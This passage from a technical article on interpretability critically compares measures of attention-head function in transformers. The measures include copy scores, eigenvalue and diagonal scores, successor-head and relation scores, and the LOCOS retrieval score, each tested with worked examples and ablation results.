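Writing out the final LayerNorm shows where the biases enter. With $o = W_{OV}\,x$ for the head's output, the logit of token $t$ is

$$\text{logit}_t = \left(\frac{o-\mu(o)}{\sigma(o)} \odot \gamma\right)\cdot u_t + \beta \cdot u_t$$

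The last term is the same for every head and every input. It adds more to some tokens' logits than to others' (in TransformerLens, 1 more for John than for Mary), so it helps some names reach the top five regardless of what the head does.

Dividing by $\sigma(o)$ limits this effect. A single head's output is usually much shorter than the full residual stream, and the division scales it up to the usual length before the bias is added. Otherwise, the bias could outweigh a weak head's output, and the head's top five tokens would be nearly the same for every name. Without $\beta$, the division doesn't affect the score, because it multiplies every logit by the same positive number.

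Biases also mean that the negative copy score isn't an exact mirror image of the ordinary one. Reversing the sign of the OV matrix reverses the OV term in the logits but not the bias term, so the new top five tokens aren't exactly the old bottom five. The head's value bias adds the same vector to the output wherever the head attends. It isn't part of the OV matrix, so whoever computes the score has to decide whether to include it and whether to reverse its sign too. These choices are unlikely to change a head's score from 95% to 20%, but they could shift a score in the middle of the range.

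### Rank without size

The copy score depends on the order of the logits, not on the gaps between them. A name that ranks first by a margin of 10 counts the same as one that ranks fifth by a margin of 0.01.

The normalisation also removes the head's overall strength. If one head's OV matrix is another's multiplied by 0.01, the two heads have identical copy scores, leaving aside value biases. But if the stronger head adds 2 to the logit difference when it attends fully to Mary, the weaker one adds only 0.02. A copy score therefore doesn't measure how much a head matters to the answer, so the size of its effect has to be measured separately, for example by its attribution or direct effect.

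A head can also be useful on IOI with a copy score of zero. Suppose that when it attends to Mary, it raises Mary's logit by 3, leaves John's unchanged, and raises the logits of ten female pronouns and titles by 4. Mary is never in the top five, but the head still adds 3 to the logit difference, because the task compares Mary with only one other name and not with the whole vocabulary, as the copy score does. Counting how often the name ranks above the other 99 on the list would be closer to the task, but it would no longer show whether the head's output is mainly about that name.

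Some other measures of copying, based on the eigenvalues or the diagonal of the token-by-token table, do take account of size.

### Copying the wrong name

The copy score measures what a head would write if it attended to a name, but not whether it does attend to one, or to which. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which Mary, not John, was the repeated name. The name movers then attended to John's first appearance and copied his name. The mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one. The name movers' copy scores stayed above 95% because the experiment didn't change the OV matrices.

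Some heads write the wrong name even in the unmodified model. Head 11.2, a backup name mover, attends more to John's first appearance than to Mary and writes mostly John's name. Where a head attends could also explain why Elhelo and Geva found so many name-copying heads outside the circuit. As they point out, the attention a head gives to a name can change with the context, so a head may be able to copy names but rarely attend to one at the end of an IOI sentence.

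The clearest example comes from a model small enough to inspect completely. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers on a symbolic version of the task. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a final marker, and the model has to give the name that wasn't repeated. With six names and two markers, the vocabulary has eight tokens, and only 60 sequences are possible. The models have no MLPs or LayerNorm, so each head's effect on the logits is exactly linear once its attention is fixed. The full table of how each input token affects each output token's logit through a head has 64 entries.

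A model with one layer and one head fails the task. Adhikari found that the head's OV matrix copies names, so each name strongly raises its own logit and slightly lowers the others. But at the final marker the head attends about equally to the first two names, so it raises both logits by about the same amount and the model gives each name a probability of about 0.5. This is much better than the one in six that a model with no attention achieves, because the head narrows the choice to the two names in the sequence.

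Adhikari doesn't report a copy score for this head. The usual top-five test would be useless with eight tokens, since a random ranking would pass 62.5% of the time. Counting only the top token would be a sensible replacement. Based on Adhikari's description of the OV matrix, all six names would probably pass that test, giving a perfect score to a head that can't do the task.

If the head attends to each of the first two names with weight $a$, and each name raises its own logit by $g$ and lowers the other's by $s$ at full attention, both logits change by $a(g-s)$ and the difference between them stays the same. A head that copies better has a larger $g$, which raises both logits equally. The head can separate them only by attending to the names unequally. Attending to the repeated name's second appearance would make the result worse, because the head would then copy that name twice.

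With a second head in the same layer, the model solves the task perfectly. Each head is half as wide as the original one, so the model has no more parameters than before. The first head attends to both names and copies them, so its output points mostly along the sum of the two names' directions. The second head's output points mostly along the right name's direction minus the wrong name's. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the wrong name and strengthens the right one. Adhikari notes that the separation is imperfect because the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

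The head that copies most cleanly therefore contributes little to the choice between the names, which is made by a head whose OV matrix only partly copies. A search for high copy scores would probably favour the wrong head. These models learned a single task with six names, so they are not evidence that GPT-2 small works this way. In GPT-2 small, the name movers both copy the names and choose between them, with the S-inhibition heads steering their attention.

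## Other measures of copying, and where they disagree

The copy score records only whether each name on a short list reaches the top five. A year earlier, Elhage and colleagues had looked for a statistic to summarise a head's effect on the whole vocabulary. They discussed several and chose one based on eigenvalues, though they said they weren't sure it was the best. The choice matters because a head can score as a clear copier on one reasonable measure and show no copying on another.

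### The full token-to-token matrix

The measures that need only weights all start from the token-by-token table described earlier. If $e_s$ is the embedding of the attended token $s$ and $u_t$ is the unembedding column of token $t$, the entry for the pair is

$$M_{st} = (W_{OV}\, e_s)\cdot u_t$$

Row $s$ shows what the head adds to every token's logit when it attends fully to $s$, leaving aside biases and the LayerNorm scale. The diagonal entry $M_{ss}$ is the token's effect on its own logit. (Elhage and colleagues put the attended token in the columns instead, which changes neither the diagonal nor the eigenvalues.)

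In GPT-2 small, $M$ is a 50,257 × 50,257 matrix, but the head's internal width limits its rank to 64, so its rows can differ from one another in at most 64 independent ways.

The copy score doesn't use the raw embedding, and neither do McDougall and colleagues, who build $M$ from the first MLP's output for each token. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) made a similar change because it gave better results. With this change, one head's top tokens showed that the head turns objects into their broader categories, while another head tended to copy. The substitution only changes the vector $e_s$ for each token, so $M$ is still a matrix and every measure below still applies.

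### Eigenvalues

An eigenvector of $M$ is a pattern of weights over tokens that the head returns as a multiple of itself, and the multiple is its eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that the tokens in the pattern raise one another's logits. The pattern might be as broad as all plural words or as narrow as the different capitalisations of one word. Elhage and colleagues' score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

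where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. It equals 1 if they are all positive and −1 if they are all negative. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but still add to the denominator, so they pull the score towards zero.

The calculation takes little compute. Reversing the order of two matrices doesn't change the non-zero eigenvalues of their product, so one can work with a 64-by-64 matrix instead of $M$ itself.

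In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree by this score. This matched what they saw in the largest entries of $M$. In a two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive scores.

A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so its score is close to zero. For a 64-by-64 matrix of independent Gaussian entries, the score's standard deviation is about 0.02. Like random ranking for the copy score, this baseline only tests whether a head differs from chance. A head that scores 0.3 is not random, but it may still be ordinary for its model.

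$S$ can be negative, so it is not the fraction of positive eigenvalues, as Adhikari describes it. One matrix in his two-head model scores −0.65. If all the eigenvalues were real and had the same magnitude, that score would mean about 17% of them were positive. In practice their magnitudes differ, and a few large eigenvalues can determine the score.

### The diagonal

One can also read the diagonal directly, without computing eigenvalues. The simplest summaries are its average and the share of tokens with a positive entry. A stricter summary is the share of tokens whose diagonal entry is among the $k$ largest in its row, which is close to the copy score but covers the whole vocabulary. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) uses measures of both kinds to study how a first-layer head feeds a second-layer one. Its diagonal score is the strength of the diagonal, and its token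 matching ratio is how often an identical token activates the second head's attention most.

The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. The numerator of $S$ is therefore the total of every token's effect on its own logit, so $S$ has the same sign as the average diagonal entry. The measures differ in what they compare the diagonal with. The eigenvalue score compares it with the size of the eigenvalues, the share of positive entries compares it with zero, and a top-$k$ count compares each entry with the rest of its row.

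### Random tokens

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wanted to study much larger models, where many layers and MLPs make eigenvalues much harder to use. They turned to a test of behaviour:

1. Run the model on 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones.
2. Project the head's output through the unembedding to get its effect on each logit.
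3. Subtract the mean effect and set negative values to zero, so that only increases remain.
4. Divide the increase for the attended token by the increase for all tokens in the sample, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1.

The copying score is an average over 10 sequences. A separate score, for prefix matching, uses the 25 tokens repeated four times and measures how much a head attends to the token that followed the current token in earlier repeats. An induction head must do both copying and prefix matching.

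Using random tokens prevents a head from scoring well merely by favouring plausible next words. However, the forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* notes that such sequences lie outside the model's training distribution. Olsson and colleagues also say they forgot to put a start marker before the sequences in the copying test, and that some heads get abnormally low scores without one. Reproducing their figures also requires knowing which denominator they used, because they give the ratio's maximum as 0.5, whereas a simple proportion would have a maximum of 1.

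In small models without MLPs, the random-token score correlates well with the eigenvalue score. This supports both scores, since the first comes from running the model and the second from its weights alone. But the evidence covers only the models in which eigenvalues are easiest to interpret.

Olsson and colleagues examined three induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model. The head that repeats text literally had a copying score of 0.89, the one that picks out lines matching an abstract pattern had 0.69, and the one that helps translate between English, French and German had 0.20. Yet the translating head also repeats random sequences verbatim, so a low positive score may mean that a head raises the logits of many other tokens along with the one it copies.

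Because of step 3, a head that lowers the attended token's logit gets −1, and so does a head that raises only the logits of unrelated tokens. The weight-based measures distinguish the two, since the eigenvalue score and the diagonal would be negative for the suppressing head and might be close to zero for the other.

How well the whole model copies is another separate measure. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained models on text in which a small part recurred many times (*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, 2022). In the worst case with 3% repeated data, the models continued a repeated paragraph of *Harry Potter* as poorly as normal models a third of their size. Their prefix-matching scores fell much less, on average to the level of models about 32% smaller. Prefix matching measures only where heads attend, so some of the remaining damage may be in what they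 write.

### One matrix, four verdicts

A vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, is enough to make the measures disagree. Suppose a head has the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 3 \\ 3 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

When the head attends to A, it adds 2 to A's logit and 3 to B's. Attending to B adds 2 to B's logit and 3 to C's, and attending to C adds 2 to C's logit and 3 to A's. In each case the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, but raises another token's logit more.

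All three diagonal entries are positive, so this head copies every token by that measure. Its top-1 copy score is 0 because the successor always ranks first, but the score rises to 1 if the input token only has to rank in the top two.

The matrix $M$ is twice the identity matrix plus three times a matrix that moves each token one place along. Three such moves return every token to its starting place, so the eigenvalues of the moving matrix are the three cube roots of 1, which are 1 and $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$. Multiplying these by 3 and adding 2 gives the eigenvalues of $M$, which are 5 and $0.5 \pm 2.6i$. They sum to 6, as does the diagonal of $M$. Their absolute values are 5, 2.65 and 2.65, which sum to 10.29, so the eigenvalue score is 6/10.29 = 0.58.

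For the random-token test, suppose the sample contains all three tokens and the head attends fully to A. Its effects on the logits are 2, 3 and 0, with a mean of 1.67. Subtracting the mean and removing the negative value leaves 0.33 for A and 1.33 for B. A therefore receives a fifth of the total, which gives a score of −0.6 if we treat the ratio as a plain share.

The eigenvalue score is high largely because of the eigenvalue 5. Its eigenvector gives all three tokens equal weight. When the head attends equally to A, B and C, all three logits rise by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The other two eigenvalues describe everything that affects the prediction. They form a complex pair, which rotates patterns of tokens into one another, in this case by about 79 degrees. Pure copying would give 0 degrees, and a pure move to the next token would give 120.

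Subtracting each row's mean from its entries removes the effect that all the logits share. This changes the eigenvalue 5 to 0 and lowers the score to 0.19. Adding 10 to every entry increases the shared effect and raises the score to 0.89. Neither change affects the model's predictions.

| Version of the matrix | Diagonal | Eigenvalue score | Top-1 copy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 2, 2 | 0.58 | 0 |
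| Row means subtracted | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 10 added to every entry | 12, 12, 12 | 0.89 | 0 |
| A's vectors ten times longer | 200, 2, 2 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

It is therefore worth centring the unembedding before computing eigenvalues or reading the diagonal. Rankings don't need this step.

With a larger vocabulary, the random-token test could give the opposite result. Suppose 50,000 tokens formed one cycle with the same values of 2 and 3. (A head of rank 64 couldn't have exactly this matrix, but it could have the same tendency for some tokens.) The eigenvalue score would hardly change, at about 0.60. But the attended token's successor would be among the other 24 sampled tokens only about once in 2,000 samples. If the denominator covers just the sample, the head would get nearly the maximum score for copying, even though it always promotes the successor more than the attended token.

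A real head of this kind might raise "5" when it attends to "4". *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) tests for this by checking whether the next number is among the top five tokens. Testing for the most likely alternative to copying is a better safeguard than raising the threshold on any copying measure.

### Long vectors and skewed eigenvectors

The last row of the table shows the effect of token norms, the lengths of the embedding and unembedding vectors. Each entry of $M$ is proportional to the length of the attended token's embedding and to the length of the promoted token's unembedding column. Making both of A's vectors ten times longer multiplies its diagonal entry by 100, and the eigenvalue score rises to 0.98. B and C still promote their successors more than themselves, but A now dominates the sum.

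GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so the length of a token's vector counts twice in the token's effect on its own logit. Dividing each entry by the lengths of its two vectors removes this effect. A top-$k$ count is less affected, because the length of the attended token's embedding scales its whole row and leaves the order unchanged. However, a long unembedding vector can still move its token up or down the rankings in every row.

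Elhage and colleagues point out that the eigenvalue score has a further weakness, because some tokens can lower their own logits even when every eigenvalue is positive. This can't happen if the matrix is normal, meaning its eigenvectors are perpendicular, but the matrix of a real head needn't be. In a normal matrix, each diagonal entry, which gives a token's effect on its own logit, is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so positive eigenvalues guarantee a positive diagonal.

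For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) over two tokens, A and B, has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its eigenvalue score is a perfect 1. But a head with this matrix promotes B whichever token it attends to. Attending to A lowers A's logit by 1 and raises B's by 2, and attending to B lowers A's by 3 and raises B's by 4.

Elhage and colleagues nevertheless regard positive eigenvalues as quite strong evidence of copying, because they are unlikely to arise by default and agreed with manual inspection. Relying on them seems fair for a first survey of a model's heads. They are weaker evidence for a claim about one head, where checking the diagonal and the rankings as well takes little extra work.

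The measures sometimes disagree because people mean different things by copying. In models slightly larger than those they analysed, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. Such a head might raise the logits of all plural nouns when it attends to one of them. It would have a positive eigenvalue for the plural pattern, but the attended noun might not be among its top five tokens. Both scores would be correct, because the head copies plurality but not particular words.

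### Which tokens and vectors count

An average over the diagonal gives every token equal weight, so the thousands of rare tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary can outweigh the few hundred that make up most text. A positive entry for a rare token may also have little effect on what the model predicts. According to TransformerLens, the final LayerNorm's bias alone adds 7.03 to the logit of a comma and subtracts 3.83 from that of " RandomRedditor". A diagonal entry of 2 would close little of that gap. Weighting tokens by how often the head attends to them in real text would make the average more meaningful, but would require data as well as the model's weights.

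An OV matrix may also act differently on the vectors a head actually receives than on arbitrary ones. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, trained a three-layer transformer to continue numerical sequences in which each vector is a multiple of the previous one plus a constant. When they plotted the combined OV matrices of the first layer, they saw nothing like the clean diagonal of a copying head. But when they applied the OV matrix to real residual stream vectors, the output was close to the input multiplied by a number between 2.1 and 2.5. A straight line accounted for 83% of the variance, compared with 60% for random vectors.

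They suggest that the heads copy within the part of the stream that represents the input and also write into the rest of it, which blurs the plot. As evidence, they report that 84% of the output's length lies outside the embedding space. This is weak evidence, because the embedding space has only 40 of the stream's 128 dimensions, and a random vector would have about 83% of its length outside it. The comparison between real and random vectors is more convincing, and suggests that a measure based on weights alone can miss copying that happens mainly on the inputs the model produces.

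### A head that copies quotation marks

In a 2026 forum post, a newcomer to interpretability applied several of these measures to one head. They trained a small transformer on texts by Nietzsche, with single characters as tokens, and computed the eigenvalue score for all 24 heads. One head in the last layer scored 0.615, and the next highest scored 0.35. They treated the top head as the only serious candidate for copying, though 0.35 is also far above what a random matrix would give.

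The score didn't show what the head copies. Neither did the eigenvectors, because each one mixes many characters and has no single pair of vector lengths to divide out. The diagonal was more useful because each entry belongs to one character. Dividing out the lengths made the copying clearer, and the quotation mark had the largest effect on its own logit, at 0.594.

This might have meant that the head closes quotations. We can't tell from the diagonal, because a straight quotation mark is the same character at either end, so closing a quotation means copying the mark that opened it. In a few test sentences, the head mostly attended to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current character. It was an induction head, and the quotation mark was just one of the characters it could copy.

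Attending to an opening bracket raises that bracket's logit, but attending to a closing bracket lowers its logit, so a head with a high eigenvalue score can suppress some of the tokens it attends to. In the off-diagonal entries, attending to "(" raises the logit of ")" by 0.556, as a head that closes brackets would. But in the test sentences, the head attended to the most recent bracket whether or not it still needed closing. The author calls these checks suggestive because they used only a handful of handwritten prompts.

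Like the copy score, the eigenvalue score and the diagonal leave out where the head attends.

| Measure | Input | What a high value means | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue score | Full token-to-token matrix | On balance, tokens or groups of tokens raise their own logits | Is high even if each token raises another one more; a few long vectors or a shared constant can dominate |
| Diagonal (average or share positive) | Full token-to-token matrix | Attending to a token raises its own logit | Ignores the rest of the row; counts rare tokens as much as common ones |
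| Random-token copying score | A model run on random tokens | Most of the increase in logits goes to the attended token | Can't separate suppression from unrelated output; uses unnatural text |
| Top-$k$ copy score | OV matrix and a list of test tokens | The attended token ranks among the $k$ most promoted | Ignores the size of the effect; depends on $k$ and the list |

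## Scoring functions other than copying

The copy score tests whether a head that attends to "Mary" ranks "Mary" near the top of its output. The same calculation works when the input and the expected output are different tokens, so we can score any function that we can write as a list of token pairs, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday". It is harder to decide which other tokens the expected output has to outrank, and how high the score must be before a head counts as carrying out the function.

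### Successor heads

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) looked for heads that map a token to the next one in an ordered sequence. The study used eight kinds of token: numerals from 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", ordinals up to "tenth", letters, and the days and months, both in full and abbreviated. Each head's output logits for every token were then computed from the weights, much as in the copy score.

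The successor score is the share of tokens on which a head passes a test. For "Monday", the head passes if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day, including "Monday". A successor head is one that passes on more than half of the tokens. Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

Unlike the copy score, the successor score compares the expected token's logit only with those of tokens of the same kind. If the input is "Monday" and the expected token is "Tuesday", a head that copies "Monday", the most likely alternative, fails, as does a head that raises all seven days equally. But a head that raised "holiday" far above "Tuesday" could still pass, so a high successor score doesn't show that the head mainly increments.

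A head that ranked the tokens at random would pass for one day of the week in seven but only one numeral in 200, and for about 3% of the dataset overall. A threshold of one half is well above that. However, 199 of the 290 tokens that have a successor are numerals (leaving aside variants with and without a leading space), so a head that increments only numerals would score 0.69 and count as a successor head. Gould and colleagues also give separate scores for each kind of token for the best heads in three models, and these are more informative than the total.

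The score also doesn't show whether a head has learned a general rule or stores 290 separate pairs. To investigate this, Gould and colleagues examined the input vectors of the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each vector into a few active features, they found features that correspond to the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 is active for "2", "32" and "172", but also for "February", "second" and "twelve". A linear classifier trained only on numerals to read the last digit was right for 94 of 102 non-numeral examples. This is good evidence that the sequences share a representation of position, which a single head could increment.

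### Twenty relations in six models

Elhelo and Geva generalised the calculation to any list of pairs. In their method, MAPS, the score of a head for a relation $R$ is

$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \in \text{top-}k(M_s)\,\right]$$

where $D_R$ is the list of pairs, $M_s$ is the row of the token-to-token matrix for the source token $s$, and the indicator is 1 if the target $t$ is among the $k$ highest entries in that row. If every target equals its source, this is a copy score. Using $-M_s$ instead gives a score for suppression.

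The 20 relations include word to first letter, country to capital, verb to past tense and English to Spanish. Elhelo and Geva kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens, which left 32 to 450 pairs per relation. They scored every head in GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two sizes of Llama-3.1, the larger with 70 billion parameters. They applied the first MLP to the embeddings in every model except the largest, where leaving it out gave better results.

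For the models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, they set $k$ to 1 for copying and name copying and to 10 for everything else. For Llama-3.1, which has about 130,000 tokens, they used 3 and 25 because a larger vocabulary contains more versions of each word. Llama-3.1 has about a dozen tokens for "please", some of them German, while Pythia has four. The larger values also cover about the same share of Llama-3.1's vocabulary as the smaller values do in the other models.

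As with the copy score, a large $k$ can give high scores to heads whose effect doesn't depend on their input, especially on relations with few possible outputs. A head that always raised the logits of the same ten pronouns would score close to 100% on noun to pronoun. With $k = 25$, a head that always raised the logits of the same 25 letters would nearly always include the right first letter.

The best first-letter head in Llama-3.1 8B scores 0.89. It can't be doing this, because a head that did would score just as well on mapping words to their last letters, and no head in the model scores above 0.27 on that relation. The pronoun scores have no built-in check like this. For any relation, one could add a check by shuffling the pairs, so that each source word has another word's target, and recomputing the score.

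Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15% on that relation. To check this threshold, they drew random matrices with the same mean and standard deviation as the trained OV matrices in each layer. In five of the six models, no random matrix reached 15% on any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

The threshold therefore excludes nearly everything that similar token embeddings could produce by chance. The comparison with random matrices isn't exact, because a matrix of independent random entries has full rank, whereas a head's width limits the rank of its OV matrix (to 64 in GPT-2 xl). The product of two thin random matrices would be a closer match. A threshold of 15% is also low, since a head can pass while failing on 85% of the pairs.

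### Relation scores against behaviour

To test whether the scores predict what heads do, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England". They projected each head's output at the last token and checked whether "London" was among the top $k$ tokens. This gave each head a second score for the relation, which they correlated with the first across heads.

In Llama-3.1 8B, when each head was made to attend only to the source word, the correlation was 0.95 for name copying and 0.44 for work to location (such as "chef" to "kitchen"). With the head's normal attention, the figures were 0.95 and 0.45. The correlation for work to location is low because no head in the model scores above 0.10 on it, so there is little variation to correlate. The high correlation for name copying also calls for some caution, because only three heads in the model pass the threshold.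 A few points far from all the others can produce a high correlation even if the scores of the remaining heads hardly agree.

Making the head attend to the source word mainly tests whether a word's early vector is an adequate substitute for what the head actually reads. Letting the head attend normally is a harder test, and many of the correlations fall in the older models. For name copying, the correlation drops from 0.97 to 0.70 in GPT-2 xl and from 0.94 to 0.62 in Pythia 6.9B.

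Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small, for example, has a name-copying score of 0.88 when the score is computed from its weights. It copies only 23% of names on the document prompt, but 92% on a prompt that lists "John->John; Donna-> Donna" before the test name.

The scores are calculated from single tokens, but they also hold for words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting, the correlation for these words was higher than for single-token words or at most 0.05 lower.

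Elhelo and Geva used ablation to test whether the models rely on high-scoring heads. They set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero at the last position of a prompt that calls for the relation, and compared the result with zeroing the same number of random heads. In Pythia 12B, zeroing the top-ranked heads reduced accuracy by at least 32% of its original value for every relation, while zeroing random heads reduced it by at most 13%.

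| Model and relation | Heads scoring at least 15% | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removal | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B, name copying | 23 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 12B, copying | 9 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, country to capital | 5 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
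| Llama-3.1 8B, name copying | 3 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, noun to pronoun | 8 | 35 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 3 | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The experiment removes many more heads than pass the threshold, because it includes heads with any score above zero, up to a limit of 150 (250 for the largest model). The results therefore support the ranking, but they don't show that the heads above 15% are the ones that matter. The last two rows are clear failures. Removing the pronoun heads has no effect, possibly because some of them raise the logits of pronouns indiscriminately, or because the model has other ways of producing the answer.

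The random heads came from anywhere in the model, while heads that implement relations are mostly in the middle and upper layers. Random heads from the same layers would have been a fairer comparison. Elhelo and Geva partly addressed this by also testing each ablated model on other relations. Removing the 75 heads for capitals barely changed Pythia 12B's accuracy on these control relations, from 0.89 to 0.90, but removing 150 heads for comparatives such as "bigger" lowered accuracy on the controls from 0.92 to 0.63.

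### Starting from the head instead of the relation

Testing a head against a list of relations can only reveal functions on the list, so Elhelo and Geva also examined heads without one. They multiplied each token's embedding by the OV matrix and picked the 30 tokens whose vectors grew most relative to their original length. For each one, they listed the five tokens whose logits the head raises most, then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern.

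An alternative is to take the largest entries of $M$, but this favours tokens whose embeddings have large norms. In GPT-2 xl, the two methods selected almost entirely different token pairs, with an average overlap of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One head in Pythia 6.9B turns "week" into "month", "month" into "year" and "years" into "decade". One in GPT-2 xl links science-fiction terms, such as "Jedi" and "lightsaber". Five graduate students checked a sample, and in 80% of cases they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. Correcting for these errors would lower the 62% to roughly 47%.

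### Answers that depend on the passage

Lists of pairs don't work for functions that depend on what a particular text says. Suppose a document mentions that Yuki lives near the Eiffel Tower, and someone asks which character has been to Paris. A head that helps with the answer might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki". No fixed list would contain that pair, and a test for copying would miss the head.

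Gema, Alex and Minervini developed a score for such heads, which they call LOCOS, in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. It starts with the contribution of each source position $j$ to the logit of the answer token $y$, at the step $t$ where the model produces it:

$$\phi_j = A_{tj}\,(W_{OV}\,x_j)\cdot u_y$$

This is direct logit attribution split by source token, for a single logit and without the division by $\sigma$. LOCOS then subtracts the contribution of the rest of the text from that of the relevant passage:

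$$S = \text{average of}\left[\;\sum_{j\in P}\phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\notin P}\phi_j\right]$$

Here $P$ is the passage, $n$ is its length in tokens and $N$ is the length of the whole text. The average covers all answer tokens in trials that the model gets mostly right. The fraction scales the second sum down to what $n$ typical tokens from the rest of the text would contribute.

In an example with made-up but realistic numbers, a 12-token passage in a text of 3,000 tokens contributes 4.7 to the logit for "Yuki". The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, or about 0.23 per 12 tokens, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives a score of about 4.5 for this trial. But 93% of the head's push towards "Yuki" comes from outside the passage. A high score therefore means that the passage contributes much more per token than the rest of the text, though it may not account for most of the head's total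 effect on the logit.

The subtraction removes contributions that are the same at every position, such as a constant preference for common words. It doesn't remove shifts that change all the logits at a position equally but vary between positions. These shifts don't affect the output probabilities, and centring the unembedding would remove them.

### Testing LOCOS by ablation

Gema and colleagues scored the heads of six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on NoLiMa, a benchmark of questions about a passage that may share no words with the answer. They then ablated the top-ranked heads by replacing each head's query vector with its average. This does not change the OV matrix but makes the head's attention nearly independent of the text. They measured performance on 800 other trials with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the model's output shares with the correct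 answer.

On Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads lowered ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating the heads chosen by the best published attention-based ranking lowered it to 0.292, and ablating random heads never lowered it below 0.358. The attention-based ranking credits a head when the token it attends to most is in the passage and is also the token the model outputs, so it is a weak baseline on this task, where the answer rarely matches the attended token. The highest score it gives any head drops from 0.97 on literal retrieval to 0.03 on NoLiMa.

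Replacing $\phi_j$ with $A_{tj}$ in the LOCOS formula, so that the score uses attention alone, gives a better test of whether it helps to include what the head writes. Ablating the top 50 heads by this score left ROUGE-L at 0.148 on Qwen3-8B. So about half of the advantage over the published ranking comes from comparing the passage with the rest of the text, and the other half comes from the OV matrix.

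Including the OV matrix also made a large difference on Qwen3-32B (0.077 with LOCOS, 0.346 with attention alone) but little on Qwen3-14B or OLMo-3.1-32B. The result was reversed on Gemma-3-27B, where ablating 20 heads chosen by attention alone lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, while ablating 20 heads chosen by LOCOS left it at 0.369.

Gema and colleagues suspected that LOCOS did worse there because it ignores how later layers change a head's output, so they added a learned linear correction for each layer. The correction closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads, but ablating only the top-ranked heads did less damage, so the reversal remains largely unexplained.

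Ablating the heads that LOCOS selects also risks circularity, because LOCOS selects heads that write towards the answer. Removing them could lower the answer's logit whether or not they retrieve anything from the passage. To test this, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 lowest-ranked heads, which all have negative scores, and performance stayed close to the level with random heads removed. They interpret the lowest-ranked heads as pushing towards the answer from elsewhere in the text, and conclude that removing such a push isn't enough to cause the collapse.

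Two problems make this test less decisive. Under the paper's derivation, a head that lowers the answer's logit when it reads the passage can also get a negative score, and removing such a head should, if anything, help the model. The scores are also heavily skewed, with a few large positive values, so the lowest-ranked heads may simply be weaker than the highest-ranked ones. A better control would use heads that raise the answer's logit as much as the top 50 do, but draw evenly on the whole text.

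Results on other tasks are stronger evidence. Ablating the same 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story. Accuracy on arithmetic and on recall of well-known facts stayed near its original level. If the heads just wrote whatever answer the model was about to give, accuracy on arithmetic and recall should have fallen too.

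However, removing the LOCOS heads did the most damage in only 6 of the 12 pairings of the six models with the two long-text benchmarks. Removing them also impaired literal retrieval in five of the six models, so "retrieval heads" is a better label for them than "non-literal retrieval heads".

The ranking within the top heads is less reliable than the group as a whole. For two models, Gema and colleagues also ran the prompt with the passage removed or scrambled, restored one head's output at a time from the normal run, and measured how far the logit difference recovered. Of the 10 heads with the largest effects, only 2 were also in the LOCOS top 10 for Qwen3-8B, and only 3 for Gemma-3-12B. Two random sets of ten out of a thousand heads would share 0.1 heads on average, so the methods agree more than chance would predict. But a place in the LOCOS top 10 is weak evidence that a head matters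 on its own. One possible reason is that other heads can do the same work when one is missing.

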